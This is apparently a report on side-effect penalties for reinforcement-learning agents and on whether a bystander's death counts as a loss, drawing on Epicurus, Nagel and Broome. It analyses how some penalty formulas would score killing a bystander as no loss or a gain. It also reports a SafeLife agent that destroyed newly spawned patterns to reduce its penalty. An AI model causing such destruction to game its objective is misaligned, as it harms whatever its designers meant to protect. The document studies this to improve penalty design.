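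penalty = Σ over i of |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

Qᵢ(s, a) is the reward the acting agent could collect for goal i after taking action a, and ∅ stands for doing nothing. Attainable utility preservation divides its penalty by the sum of the Qᵢ(s, ∅), multiplies it by a weight λ, and subtracts the result from the task reward.

This family of penalties has been tested on the removal of a bystander, in an environment called Damage. A simulated person paces across a small grid between the acting agent and its goal, and disappears if the agent touches him. An agent with no penalty walked straight to the goal and bumped into him. All six penalized agents that Turner and colleagues tested, including one using relative reachability, reached the goal without touching him. In the version with auxiliary goals, the designers generated those goals at random, and none was designed to protect the person. A random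 goal gives different rewards to states with and without him, so his disappearance changes what the agent could achieve.

Turner and colleagues also prove that adding a constant to every auxiliary reward leaves the penalty unchanged. The constant raises Qᵢ(s, a) and Qᵢ(s, ∅) equally and cancels, because the acting agent continues to exist in both futures. The constant may not cancel in penalties that use Bo's own value function, because Bo may exist in only one of the futures.

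The zero convention applies again when the acting agent's own activity stops. Reaching the goal ends the episode, so the agent can no longer pursue any auxiliary goal and every Qᵢ is 0. Because the random rewards are positive, the penalty equals the whole scale. The agent's net reward for finishing is therefore 1 − λ, and it never finishes if λ is above 1.

The success in Damage also has a narrow basis, because the penalty would have given the same protection to a cardboard figure that moved the same way and vanished on contact. Turner and colleagues suggest that in complex settings a designer might replace random goals with a few relevant ones, such as handling vases, cleaning and making widgets. A worker's death would then count only if it affected the vases, the floor or the widgets, so the penalty for killing a worker who sat in a corner and affected none of them would be zero.

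Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, give a reason for measuring the acting agent's abilities, which is that its owners may want it to do something else later in the same place. When the current task ends, they add

β · Σ F(i) · γ^Nᵢ

where each future task i is to reach a particular state, F(i) is the probability of that task, and Nᵢ is the number of steps it would take. (In a world with chance, they use the expected value of γ^Nᵢ.) On this account, Bo's death is bad because the robot can no longer bring him tea.

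F gives every state the same probability, so the possible tasks include reaching states in which Bo is dead, and killing him brings those states closer. Suppose a world has two states, Bo alive and Bo dead, killing him takes one step, and γ is 0.9. The average of γ^Nᵢ is (1 + 0.9)/2 = 0.95 before the killing and (0 + 1)/2 = 0.5 afterwards. The death still counts as a loss, but progress towards the second task slightly reduces it. A revised version gives no credit for doing better than the baseline. In a world without chance, this means using the smaller of the two values of γ^Nᵢ for each task, so the average after the killing is (0 + 0.9)/2 = 0.45.

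### Imagining the bystander's place

An acting agent could instead estimate how others fare by imagining itself in their position. Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman (2019), in *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning*, train a network to estimate

β · (value of the agent's own situation) + (1 − β) · (value of the other's situation)

where β is now a selfishness weight between 0 and 1. To get the second value, the program swaps the two agents' positions and asks what the acting agent would expect there, by its own standards.

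In their first experiment, a robot shares a room with a cat that wanders at random. When they collide, whichever was above or to the right harms the other. If the cat is harmed, it is removed from the environment, and if the robot is harmed, the episode ends. The robot receives 1 for every step it stays operative, up to 500 steps. The more selfish robots harmed the cat more often and found it easier to survive, because the cat was the only danger in the room. The less selfish robots took longer to learn, but eventually survived without harming the cat.

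The fall in harms suggests that losing the cat counted as a loss in this program, because the robot's rewards are positive and an imagined end to them lowers the value. But the published algorithm doesn't specify what the other's situation is worth once there is no cat to swap places with, and the choice could reverse the result. Suppose the robot's own value is 80 with the cat around and 100 without it, the cat's position is also worth 80, and β is 0.5. The combined value starts at 80. Removing the cat lowers it to 50 if the program assigns the missing cat 0, but raises it to 100 if the program uses the robot's value alone.

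Bussmann and colleagues propose two extensions that would also need care. The first averages over several other agents, but an average can rise when someone dies. The second follows the "silver rule", not doing to others what you wouldn't want done to you, by counting only negative rewards. Nobody in the cat's world receives negative rewards, so the cat's death only takes away positive ones, and this version would count it as no harm.

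The self-imagination method of Tong and colleagues combines the imagined swap with random goals. Its term for the other person is

(1/N) · Σ over i of [Qᵢ(other's state, a) − Qᵢ(other's state, ∅)]

where N is the number of random reward functions, all with rewards from 0 up to 1. A person who is free to move can go to the state with the best reward, worth nearly 1 a step. A person trapped in a vat gets whatever reward the vat happens to have, which averages 0.5. With a discount factor of 0.9, freedom is worth nearly 10, being trapped is worth about 5, and death, if the program gives it 0, is the worst of the three.

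Most people would choose that order, but it depends on the range of the random rewards. If the designer drew them from between −1 and 0, freedom would be worth nearly 0, being trapped about −5, and death 0. Killing a trapped person would then score as well as freeing him.

The experiments don't test either case, because the agent can only move, smash vats or stand still. It can learn about being trapped, since it sometimes enters a vat itself and stays there until the episode ends, but it has no corresponding way to learn about death.

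### Options and power

A designer who doubts that rewards can capture what death takes away might count what a bystander is able to do. Alamdari and colleagues describe a version based on options, a technical term for skills that an agent can begin in some states and carry through by a fixed rule. The states in which it can begin form the option's initiation set, written I. When the acting agent finishes in state s′, it receives an extra

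α₂ · Σ P(I) · [1 if s′ is in I, otherwise 0]

In their example, five agents may later want to collect a package from a locked mail room, and the acting agent decides where to leave the key. One place is open to two of the five, another to four, and a third, farther away, to all of them. The acting agent left the key in the first place when α₂ was 1, in the second when it was 5, and in the third when it was 25.

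If a state with a dead agent lies outside that agent's initiation set, the acting agent receives a penalty of α₂/5 for killing one of the five, which is 5 when α₂ is 25. No term can be lower than 0, so removing an agent is never a gain. But the penalty is no larger than for locking the agent out, and killing an agent that is already locked out adds no penalty. The designer also has to define the initiation sets so that they exclude states where the agent is dead. In the mail-room experiment, the sets depend on where the key is, so an acting agent that could kill someone would receive no penalty if it then left the key in the common area.

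A second version multiplies each available option by its value, which brings back the problem with negative rewards. If collecting a package takes ten steps at −1 each, an available option contributes −10 and an unavailable one 0, before weighting, so the acting agent would do best to hide the key where nobody could reach it. Alamdari and colleagues also suggest giving a negative weight to options that the acting agent dislikes, such as a deer eating the vegetables. This is meant to give the agent a reason to build a fence, but it would also give the agent the same reason to kill the deer.

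Empowerment is a more general measure of ability. It is the greatest amount of information, in bits, that an agent's choice of action can carry about the state that follows. An agent that can bring about any of eight outcomes for certain has an empowerment of log₂ 8 = 3 bits, and an agent with only one possible outcome has 0. *Empowerment* (2013), an introduction to the measure by Christoph Salge, Cornelius Glackin and Daniel Polani, notes that having no options lowers empowerment, which gives a robot a reason to avoid getting stuck. A more recent paper on the measure is *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026).

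Here zero is also the minimum, because a choice can't carry less than no information. If Bo has 3 bits, an injury that halves his options lowers him to 2, and death lowers him to 0. A penalty on his lost empowerment is then 1 for the injury and 3 for the death. Death therefore never counts as an improvement, and no injury is penalized more than death. The weakness is that locking Bo in a cupboard where nothing he does makes any difference also leaves him with 0 bits, so killing him after that adds no penalty.

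Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, build on this tradition, in which they credit Salge and Polani with a deeper treatment of the case of a single human in 2017. They define a person's power as

W = log₂ X, where X = Σ over goals g of V(g)^ζ

V(g) is the probability that the person attains goal g, and ζ is a number above 1 that gives more weight to reliable choices than to gambles. The range of goals is wide enough that every outcome fulfils at least one, which keeps X above 0. A person who can bring about any one of four outcomes with certainty has X = 4 and a power of 2 bits.

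This formula can give a number for a dead person without any special rule. Suppose we model Bo after his death as someone whose actions no longer change anything. Events still fulfil some of the possible goals. If only one outcome is possible, X is 1 and his power is 0. If four outcomes are equally likely and ζ is 2, X is 4 × (1/4)² = 1/4 and his power is −2. A living person with no influence over events would get the same figures.

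Zero is therefore not the minimum here, and a designer who simply enters zero power for the dead would make death a gain for a living person at −2. Dropping the dead would be worse still. Heitzig and Potham combine everyone's power into the robot's reward as

U = −(Σ over people of X^−ξ)^η

with ξ at least 1 and η above 1, so that taking power from someone who has little costs the robot more. Every person in the sum lowers U, however powerful they are. With ξ at 1, η at 2, and Ana, Bo and Cy each at X = 4, U is −0.75² ≈ −0.56. If Bo dies and stays in the sum at X = 1, U falls to −2.25. If the program leaves him out, U rises to −0.25. This reward protects Bo only if he stays in the sum after his death.

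### Destroying new patterns in SafeLife

No trained agent in these experiments killed a bystander because of a side-effect penalty. The nearest case is in *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019), where a penalty on physical change led an agent to destroy patterns it would otherwise have left alone. SafeLife is a grid based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells come alive or die depending on how many living neighbours they have. In one type of level, the agent earns points for removing red cells. Fragile green patterns are nearby, and devices called spawners keep producing yellow ones at random.

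During training, the agent received a penalty of λ for every cell that changed from its starting state, and got the λ back if it restored the cell. Wainwright and Eckersley chose this rule for its simplicity and didn't expect it to do well on a changing board. They then measured side effects separately, against an inaction baseline. Because yellow patterns are random, their score is about 0.1 even if the agent never touches them. The results are averages over 100 levels, each played ten times:

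| Penalty λ | Share of task completed | Green side effects | Yellow side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.76 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.23 | 0.91 |
| 1.0 | 0.29 | 0.10 | 0.87 |
| 1.5 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.11 |

The smallest penalty reduced the damage to green patterns only slightly and increased the damage to yellow ones tenfold. The yellow patterns weren't there at the start, so the agent lowered its penalty by destroying them. Wainwright and Eckersley add that in an otherwise empty region with spawners, such an agent would rather destroy the spawners than let them produce anything. At the highest penalty, the agent did almost nothing, so the yellow patterns were safe again. The effect was much weaker in levels where the task was to create patterns. The yellow score there was about 0.1 up to λ = 1.0 and 0.27 at λ = 1.5.

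This penalty counts grid cells, which have no interests, instead of agents. But it would also count a person who walked into the room after the robot started as a change to the room, so it would reward the robot for removing him. An agent-indexed penalty wouldn't reward this, but it would also have no loss term for him if the designer had listed only the people present at the start.

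## Can ceasing to exist be a loss for the one who ceases?

If an agent can kill, the designer of its side-effect penalty has to decide whether Bo loses anything by dying. Most designers of these penalties never had to decide this because their agents couldn't kill anyone. About 2,300 years ago, the Greek philosopher Epicurus argued in his *Letter to Menoeceus* that death "is nothing to us", which would make Bo's loss zero. Most of his modern opponents hold the deprivation account, on which death is bad for someone to the extent that it deprives them of a good life they would otherwise have had.

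The dispute is about whether Bo's death is bad for Bo, since no one in it denies that his death is bad for his family. Both sides usually assume that death ends his existence, which the philosopher Fred Feldman calls the termination thesis. Feldman rejects this thesis. Cushing, in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, quotes him as holding that most of us will go on existing after death, as corpses.

### The argument in the letter

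Epicurus held that good and evil require awareness and that death ends all awareness. He added that death comes only when we no longer exist.

"Death" can mean the process of dying or the condition of being dead. An Epicurean can admit that the pain of dying is bad, because the Epicurean argument concerns only being dead. An Epicurean therefore counts only the pain if the robot hurts Bo for two steps before he dies, and counts nothing if it kills him painlessly in his sleep.

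The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Death* (2002), an article last revised in July 2026, contains a reconstruction of the argument in nine steps. A shorter version is:

1. Only experiences are good or bad for a person in themselves. Pleasant ones are good and painful ones are bad.
2. Anything else is good or bad for a person only if it causes them to have such experiences.
3. Being dead is not an experience and causes none.
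4. So being dead is neither good nor bad for the person who is dead.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so a critic has to reject one of them. A critic who accepts the termination thesis also has to accept the third premise, and so has to reject the first or the second.

Cushing defends the argument but concedes that it has odd results. It seems to make attempted murder worse for the victim than successful murder. By this reasoning, Julius Caesar would not have been harmed if he had died before he had time to speak to Brutus. The program that skips the dead similarly treats shoving Bo as worse than killing him, with a penalty of 6 for the shove and 0 for the killing.

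The argument also rules out death as a benefit. Pavelich (2020) defends this consequence in *Is It Possible to Be Better Off Dead?*, arguing that death can't be good for someone, however painful their life is, because it leaves nobody to enjoy the relief. An Epicurean would therefore put Bo's loss at 0 whether he receives 1 or −1 a step. Dropping Bo from the sum is an Epicurean rule because it gives this result. The zero convention from reinforcement learning is not, since it gives a loss of 10 in the first case and a gain of 10 in the second.

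### Does a harm have to be felt?

The first premise implies that nothing is bad for us in itself unless we experience it. The philosopher Thomas Nagel challenged this in his 1970 essay "Death". He argued that if a man's friends betray him, that is a misfortune for him even if he never finds out.

In *How Does Death Harm the Deceased?*, Cyr describes how the debate continued. An Epicurean can answer that the betrayed man could have found out, whereas a dead man can't find out anything. John Martin Fischer therefore added to the example a character named White, who would stop anyone who tried to tell the man. Now the man can't find out either, and the betrayal still seems bad for him.

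Cushing isn't persuaded. He suspects that we can't help imagining the man finding out, and that the real harm occurs then. If the man did find out and sincerely didn't care, we might say that his friends had never harmed him. Cushing also suggests that the friends wrong the man without harming him. A state such as being dead can't betray anyone, so we may learn little about death from the example.

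Another way to reject the first premise is to hold that it is good for us to get what we want and bad for us not to, whether or not we notice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a parent who wants a distant child to be happy. If the child is happy, the parent has what they wanted, even if they never hear about it. On this view, if Bo wants to see his grandchildren graduate, killing him is bad for him because it thwarts that desire, even if he dies asleep.

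Bo might protect himself from loss by replacing every plan with a conditional one, such as "if I live, let my book succeed", which his death could not thwart. A penalty that counted only thwarted desires would then give the robot a reason to talk him out of his plans before killing him. But death also prevents people from forming and fulfilling new desires, so a penalty would have to count those future desires too. The encyclopedia article credits this reply about new desires to the philosopher Steven Luper.

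For artificial bystanders, designers have given up the first premise. The second agent in Craft-World receives −1 for every step, but nobody claims that it feels anything. A designer who counts its lost reward as a loss is measuring how well it does at its task. A designer could apply the same formula to a human's pleasures or fulfilled desires, so the value function doesn't determine which of them matters.

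### Harm by prevention

Nagel's other objection is to the second premise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains the objection with two cases of unconsciousness, which causes no experiences. An anaesthetic before an operation is good for the patient because it prevents pain, but the same drug would be bad for him if it made him sleep through a joyous occasion. An Epicurean who keeps the second premise has to hold that the anaesthetic does the patient no good unless it leads to pleasure later, which is hard to believe even for someone who thinks that only pleasure and pain matter.

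Critics therefore replace the second premise with the claim that an event is bad for someone to the extent that it makes their life as a whole worse than it would otherwise have been. Broome, in *The Badness of Death and the Goodness of Life*, points out that harm is comparative in a way that badness isn't. Even if pleasant experiences are the only good things in Bo's life, a shorter life may contain fewer of them. Broome concludes, as he had in *What is your life worth?* (2008), that hedonism, the view that only pleasure and pain matter in themselves, implies that death normally harms us.

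Epicurus would have replied that a longer life isn't a better one. He said a wise person chooses time the way they choose food, taking the most pleasant portion rather than the largest. Mitsis, in *Epicurus on Death and the Duration of Life*, connects this with Epicurus's doctrine that infinite and finite time contain equal pleasure if we measure the limits of pleasure by reason. Cicero complained that this contradicts hedonism, because if pleasure makes us happy, more time in pleasure should make us happier. Mitsis finds some support for the doctrine in the Roman poet Lucretius, who compared the time after death with the time before birth.

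A designer who measures Bo's interests with a value function can't adopt this reply. The function adds up rewards over time, so if Bo receives a reward of 1 per step, ten steps are worth more to Bo than three. To follow Epicurus, the designer would need a measure on which a complete pleasure doesn't get better by lasting longer.

Cushing has a different objection to comparisons. If a better life he might have had can make his present one a harm, he asks, why should the comparison stop at death? In some possible world he is an immortal philosopher-king, so by this reasoning he must be suffering an enormous harm right now. Jeff McMahan tries to limit the comparison to what would have happened without the causes of the person's death, with everything up to that point as similar as possible. Cushing replies that this limit comes only from the question McMahan chose to ask, and that the other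 possible lives can still be compared.

This objection matters less for a side-effect penalty, which the designer has chosen to measure how much the robot's action changed things for Bo. The penalty compares his life with a single baseline, such as the life he would have had if the robot had stayed idle. He wouldn't have been a philosopher-king in that life either, so the robot incurs no penalty for his not being one. The baseline may be a poor one, but it doesn't create an unlimited number of harms.

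### Who bears the loss?

Someone may accept that prevention can be harmful but still doubt that it can harm the dead. Cyr finds two arguments in the claim that we no longer exist when death comes. The first is that death leaves nobody to harm, and the second is that there is no time at which death harms the person who dies.

Martha Nussbaum's version of the no-subject argument starts from the principle that an event can be good or bad for someone only if that person exists at the time and could experience it. A dead person doesn't exist, so being dead isn't bad for that person. Betrayal and anaesthesia don't refute this principle, because in both cases the person is still alive and could have experiences.

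Nagel describes a case closer to death, in which a brain injury reduces an intelligent adult to the mental condition of a contented infant, and a custodian satisfies all his remaining desires. Most people would call this a severe misfortune for him, though he doesn't mind it. Nussbaum replies that the example is persuasive partly because the damaged person continues to exist. Cushing suggests that the injured man may no longer be the same person. Cushing also doubts that we could rightly insist the man was worse off if he recovered enough to tell us he was happy.

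This injury might count as a removal in this report's sense, because the man may no longer function as an agent. But he is still alive and may have more pleasant days than before. A program that scored him by his contentment would record no loss and might record a gain. The designer therefore has to decide whether Vᵢ measures only what a bystander feels, and then ask what value to assign to the dead.

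In other examples, the person is already dead when the supposed harm occurs. According to tradition, Virgil wanted his friends to burn the *Aeneid* at his death. In later work that Cyr quotes, Nussbaum finds it plausible that the poem's survival and influence changed the significance of Virgil's life. If so, burning it might have been bad for him, although he would never have known. A committed Epicurean will deny this. Fischer calls the result a "dialectical stalemate", because each side judges every new example by the view it already holds.

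We can avoid the stalemate by saying that the loss belongs to Bo himself, the man who was alive, and not to his corpse or to anything that survives his death. He exists in both the baseline and the outcome, but lives longer in one than in the other. Nagel makes a similar point when he says that the person who suffers the loss has a definite place and time, even if the loss itself doesn't.

Broome considers a parallel argument about a couple who decide not to have a child. Not creating the child harms nobody, since there is no child to suffer from it, but he argues that the decision may still make the world worse. An agent-indexed penalty adds up losses to particular bystanders, so it has no term for a loss that nobody bears. Bo does bear his loss, because the robot shortened his life. PettingZoo's fixed list doesn't distinguish an agent that has died from one that never existed, but a record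 of whole lives would, because it would contain a short life for the first and none for the second.

### When does it happen?

Jens Johansson's formulation of the timing argument has two premises. Anything bad for a person is bad for them at some time, and there is no time at which death is bad for the person who dies. These premises imply that death isn't bad for that person.

The time in question is when someone suffers the harm, which may differ from when someone causes it. In Broome's example, he causes the harm when he drops a banana skin on the road, but you suffer it later, when you slip on the skin and fall.

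To compare the possible answers, suppose that on Sunday, Bo is looking forward to a concert on Friday, and the robot kills him painlessly on Monday. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes these answers and the main objections to them.

Julian Lamont holds that Bo suffers the loss when something ensures that he won't get a good otherwise available to him, which the killing does on Monday. But if Bo had caught a virus on Monday and fallen ill on Friday, we would say that the infection made him worse off on Friday. It is unclear why a missed concert should be different.

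George Pitcher holds that death can thwart a desire that someone has while still alive. On Sunday, Bo wants to hear the concert, and it is already true that his death will prevent him. On this view, the loss falls on Sunday. His death makes it true that the desire he has then will go unfulfilled, without having to cause anything in the past. David Velleman objects that how well someone is doing now depends on the present, not on a relation to the future.

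Neil Feit and Ben Bradley place the loss on Friday, when Bo would have been enjoying the concert. This fits the case of the anaesthetic, which makes someone worse off during the event they miss because of it. But their view seems to require Bo to have some level of welfare on Friday, when he no longer exists.

Nagel thinks the misfortune of death has no precise location in time. William Grey takes this to mean that it has blurred edges, like the onset of baldness. But even a blurred period has to come before, during or after the death, so Grey still has to choose, and he chooses after.

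One answer is that the loss is not bad for Bo at any time. Johansson calls this view atemporalism. It rejects the premise that whatever is bad for someone must be bad for them at a time. Bo's actual life contains less good than the life he would have had, and this is true without being an event on any particular day, just as 6 is less than 7 without that being an event.

Broome defends the last answer with the example of a book. A publisher cuts the final chapter and changes nothing else. The book is now six thousand words shorter, but no remaining page has lost a word. Every word in either version is on some page, but to count the missing words we have to compare the two whole versions. In the same way, every pleasure in Bo's life can have a date even though the loss of his later pleasures has none.

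This seems to be the best reply to the timing argument. It shows that Epicurus's conclusion doesn't follow even if he is right that death harms nobody at any time. It also doesn't require a theory of how someone could be worse off at a particular time after dying.

A designer can penalize the robot on Monday without deciding when Bo suffers the loss. The stepwise baseline already works this way. A penalty that compared Bo's actual reward with his baseline reward each day would require the designer to decide what to enter for him on Friday.

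### Zero welfare or none

One possible entry is zero, which would mean that Bo is doing neither well nor badly on Friday. The alternative is to leave the entry blank, because a person who no longer exists can't be doing well, badly or anywhere in between.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, only something capable of faring well or badly can have a welfare level of zero. A person is at zero when their goods and evils cancel out, or when they have neither for a while. A shoe or a bag of concrete has no welfare level, not even zero, and the article puts the dead in the same group. By this test, Bo may be at zero during a dreamless sleep but has no welfare level once he is dead, although he feels nothing in either state.

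Those who place the loss on Friday can answer part of this. Some philosophers hold that past and future things are as real as present ones, so we can still refer to Socrates and truthfully say that he lacks joy. This gives them someone to whom they can attribute the loss. But lacking joy isn't enough to show that his welfare is zero, since a bag of concrete also lacks joy and doesn't have zero welfare as a result.

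Broome explains the difference with Admiral Nelson's arms. After Nelson lost his right arm at Santa Cruz de Tenerife, he was a man without a right arm. After he died at Trafalgar, it was no longer true that he had a left arm, but only because he no longer existed. He hadn't lost that arm, which was still attached to his body. Losing the right arm is like having a zero entered in a database record, whereas dying is like having no record.

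This distinction matters to the penalty. Suppose that Bo would have lived for ten more steps and that the robot kills him after three. Write w(t) for what step t is worth to him, and count all the steps in full, without discounting. If he lives for T steps in the baseline and k in the outcome, and the steps before his death are the same in both, the difference between the two lives is

loss = [w(1) + … + w(T)] − [w(1) + … + w(k)] = w(k + 1) + … + w(T)

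The formula has no term for Bo after his death. It subtracts the total value of the steps he lived from the total value of the steps he would have lived. If each step is worth 1 to him, the loss is 10 − 3 = 7.

This report compares three rules by applying them to the same killing. A negative value means that the death counts as a gain, before any max(0, …) sets it to zero.

| Rule | Bo's level after death | Loss at 1 a step | Loss at −1 a step |
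|---|---|---|---|
| Add losses over survivors | None | 0 | 0 |
| Keep a fixed list and enter zeros | Zero | 7 | −7 |
| Compare whole lives | No level needed | 7 | −7 |

The sum over survivors assigns Bo no welfare level, and there is a good case for that, but it doesn't follow that he loses nothing. The timing argument makes the same mistake when it concludes that Bo isn't harmed because there is no time at which he is worse off. By comparing whole lives, the designer can accept that the dead have no welfare level and still count what Bo loses.

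Entering zeros gives the same total as comparing lives, so a designer can enter zeros for Bo as bookkeeping without believing that he exists in a neutral condition. Similarly, we could enter zero for each page of the book's missing chapter and get the right word count without implying that the book ended with blank pages.

The shortcut fails if the designer takes averages. Bo's average over the steps he lives is 1 whether he lives for ten steps or three, so comparing averages shows no loss. Adding seven zeros to the shorter life lowers its average to 0.3. Without those zeros, the penalty has to use the total for each life if length is to matter.

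The comparison also doesn't determine what a step of life is worth, so if each step is valued at −1, death still counts as a gain. The designer no longer has to assign a level of well-being to the dead, but must still decide when life is worth living.

### Wrong without harm

An Epicurean who rejects all these replies needs some other reason for the robot not to kill Bo. One is the effect on other people: if Ana loves Bo, his death lowers her value, and a sum over survivors will include her loss. But in the corridor example Bo's death affects neither Ana nor Cy, so this reason adds nothing to the penalty. It also leaves out Bo, whose death should matter for his own sake.

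Cushing argues that killing someone wrongs them even though being dead doesn't harm them. A living person has a right of self-determination, and a murderer has no right to destroy its basis. The victim suffers this wrong while alive, when the murderer acts, so it is clear who suffers it and when. Cushing compares it to secret betrayal and to slavery, which would have been wrong even if it had left the enslaved people better off. He expects that Epicurus would have rejected the idea of a wrong without a harm.

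Cushing's account protects Bo even if his future would have been bad, because his right doesn't depend on how much pleasure he had left. But it is unclear why destroying the basis of a right matters so much if the owner loses nothing by it. The account also leaves out any bystander without a right of self-determination. That may include a baby or the cat in Bussmann and colleagues' experiment, so a designer would need another reason to protect them.

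Burley suggests in *Epicurus, Death, and the Wrongness of Killing* that an Epicurean may treat the wrongness of killing as a basic moral certainty, which needs no further justification. This would let a designer forbid the robot to kill Bo, but it is less helpful for deciding which other agents the rule should protect. Few people think it wrong to kill a dust mite, so to decide about the cat or an artificial agent, the designer needs to know what makes Bo different from the mite.

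An Epicurean can also appeal to uncertainty. A demolition worker who can't rule out that someone is inside a building has a reason not to blow it up, even if it turns out to be empty. Similarly, an Epicurean who can't rule out that death would harm Bo has a reason not to kill Bo, even if death is in fact harmless. That reason comes from Bo's interest in avoiding harm.

This reason may be too weak. Suppose a designer multiplies the loss of 10 from Bo's death by the probability that the deprivation account is right. The penalty for killing Bo exceeds the penalty of 6 for shoving him only if that probability is above 0.6. A designer who thinks Epicureanism is more likely true than false must put it below 0.5, which keeps the penalty for killing below 5. The robot would then be penalized more for shoving Bo than for killing him. *死の悪のエピクロス主義と殺人の不正さ*, a Japanese paper on Epicureanism and the wrongness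 of killing, finds four problems with the argument from uncertainty. It concludes that Epicureans still haven't adequately explained why killing is wrong, and that this is reason enough to reject their view.

Even so, a designer doesn't have to settle whether death harms Bo before penalizing the robot for killing him. If killing wrongs him, or is simply forbidden, the designer can add a separate penalty for the act. In the corridor, this penalty has to exceed 6 for killing Bo to be penalized more than shoving him. Because it doesn't come from his value function, it stays the same whether the designer values his life at 1 or −1 per step.

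## How large is the loss on the deprivation account?

A designer who accepts the deprivation account also gets a way to calculate how much a death takes away. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy bases the calculation on lifetime welfare, the balance of goods over evils in someone's whole life. The harm that an event does to a person is

harm = lifetime welfare without the event − lifetime welfare with it

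A negative result means the event was a benefit. A visit to the dentist hurts, but it is good for you overall if you would otherwise have had months of toothache.

The encyclopedia applies this to Hilda, who dies painlessly at 25. If she had lived, she would have had 25 good years and then five years of suffering. The article gives no values for these years, so those here and below are invented. Suppose each year she lived was worth 6 to her, each later good year would have been worth 8, and each bad one −4.

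- Without the death: 25 × 6 + 25 × 8 − 5 × 4 = 330
- With the death: 25 × 6 = 150
- Harm: 330 − 150 = 180

Both lives include her first 25 years, so those years cancel out. In a second version of the case, her future would have been 25 bad years followed by five better ones. Reversing the signs makes her future worth −200 + 20 = −180, so dying at 25 benefits her by 180.

The result can also change sign during a single life. In the first version, Hilda's death at 40 would be a loss of 60. At 48, she has two good years left, worth 16, and five bad ones, worth −20, so her death would count as a benefit of 4 even though she is enjoying her life. With a yearly discount factor of 0.9, the same death would be a loss of about 2, because the suffering comes later and counts for less.

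### From a harm to a penalty

The deprivation account compares the future that a removed bystander would have had, Vᵢ(baseline), with having no future, which contains nothing good or bad. McClure, in *Death and Prudential Deprivation*, puts this formally by treating death as a "null future" with a wellbeing of zero. The designer should therefore give a removed bystander the value of a future spent entirely at the neutral level, the point at which continued life is neither good nor bad for the one who lives it:

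loss = Vᵢ(baseline) − value at the neutral level

Death should be scored as zero only if a neutral year scores zero. Suppose a designer adds 10 to every yearly score, so that Hilda's good years are worth 18, her bad years 6 and a neutral year 10. Her remaining 30 years then total 480, and 30 neutral years total 300. The loss is still 180, whereas scoring her death as zero would make it 480. Comparing her remaining years with neutral years therefore removes the effect of the arbitrary constant in a reward function, provided that someone can say where the neutral level is.

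Under the formula, removing an agent is not always the greatest possible harm. Someone with one good year left loses 8 by dying, and Hilda's loss in the second version is −180. An injury can also be a greater loss than death, as when Bo's broken wrist left him below zero.

The loss is finite only if the bystander's life would have ended anyway or the penalty discounts later steps. A machine that its owners keep repairing might run indefinitely. If each step is worth 1 to it, removing it is a loss of 100 with a discount factor of 0.99, 1,000 with a factor of 0.999, and an unlimited amount without discounting.

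Nagel says that Keats, who died young, lost more than Tolstoy, who died at 82, but he doesn't conclude that Tolstoy lost little. Seen from the outside, human beings can't live much longer than a hundred years, but each person experiences their own future as open-ended. Nagel adds that dying at 80 would be a tragedy if people normally lived for a thousand years. A penalty with an ordinary baseline matches the outside view, because it counts only the years Tolstoy would have had if the robot had done nothing.

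Nagel also gives a reason to doubt that death is ever a benefit. He thinks experience has positive value of its own, so life can be worth living even when its bad elements outweigh its good ones. In the second version of Hilda's case, an extra value of more than 6 a year would make her death a loss again. The encyclopedia takes him to mean that this value outweighs any amount of misery, and objects that people facing surgery would rather be unconscious than suffer. But Nagel concedes that enough particular evils can "perhaps" outweigh it, so his extra value works like a constant added to each year's reward, which makes negative losses rarer but still possible.

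*Death's Distinctive Harm* argues that death harms even those who die by rational suicide or justified euthanasia, because it restricts their autonomy in a way that nothing else does. A designer persuaded by this could add a fixed amount to the loss for every removal. That would still not make each removal the worst possible harm, since the paper accepts that suicide can be rational. McClure rejects David Benatar's related view that being destroyed is itself a harm. He imagines someone who dies for an instant and then continues a good life, and thinks it hardly seems right to call her destruction bad for her. Benatar could answer that the harm lies in being destroyed permanently.

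### Goods that people never had

Critics object that the formula implies harm almost everywhere, a problem the encyclopedia calls harmless preclusion. Someone of ordinary intelligence might have had a much better life as a genius, yet not being a genius doesn't seem to harm them. Rubio, in *Death's Shadow Lightened*, adapts an example from the philosopher Kai Draper, in which Alice is served pretzels on a plane but not given a magic lamp. The lamp's genie would have improved her life enormously, so the formula implies that not getting the lamp is a grave harm. An Epicurean can then say that losing years of life to death is as harmless as not getting the lamp.

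Draper proposes counting only goods that a person could reasonably expect. Ben Bradley accepts that Alice was harmed but suggests that some harms, even grave ones, don't merit concern. Another option, discussed in the encyclopedia, is to count only goods that it is important to have. That might exclude genius, but then taking away a genius's talent would apparently be harmless too.

The penalty's single baseline avoids most of this, as it did with Cushing's philosopher-king, because Alice has no lamp in the baseline either. The penalty also uses expected values, so unlikely goods count for little. If a lamp would be worth a million to Alice and her chance of getting one is one in a billion, the lamp adds 0.001 to her baseline value. This achieves much of what Draper wants, and we don't have to decide which expectations are reasonable.

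A good that someone was likely to receive still counts in full. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, you are about to be given a winning lottery ticket when its owner has a stroke and dies. Suppose instead that the robot kills him. His remaining life is worth 180 to him, and the jackpot would be worth 300 to you. The penalty is 480, of which 300 is for your lost jackpot.

Rubio's main objection compares an epidemic with three ordinary losses, stipulating that the total deprivation is the same in each case. The epidemic kills everyone in a remote village that nobody outside will miss. In the other cases, a group of card sharps narrowly fail to win millions from a casino, a pension fund cuts its payments by a fifteenth, and hackers take a dating website offline for a day, so that the people who would have met never find anyone else. Rubio thinks that if we could prevent only one of these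 events, we would choose the epidemic, but the deprivation account treats them as equally bad. He concludes that deprivation can't be the serious harm we take death to be, and he sides with Epicurus.

An agent-indexed penalty with equal weights has the feature Rubio objects to. Killing 100 villagers who would each lose 180 adds 18,000 to it, and so does taking 1 from each of 18,000 pensioners. But without agreeing with Epicurus, a designer can distinguish these cases by giving more weight to losses for people with worse lives. The villagers who die young end up with much less lifetime welfare than the pensioners or the card sharps, so the epidemic would count as worse. These weights would have to depend on whole lives instead of current values, and they would increase the penalty less if the villagers were 80-year-olds who had already had long and happy lives.

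### The time before birth

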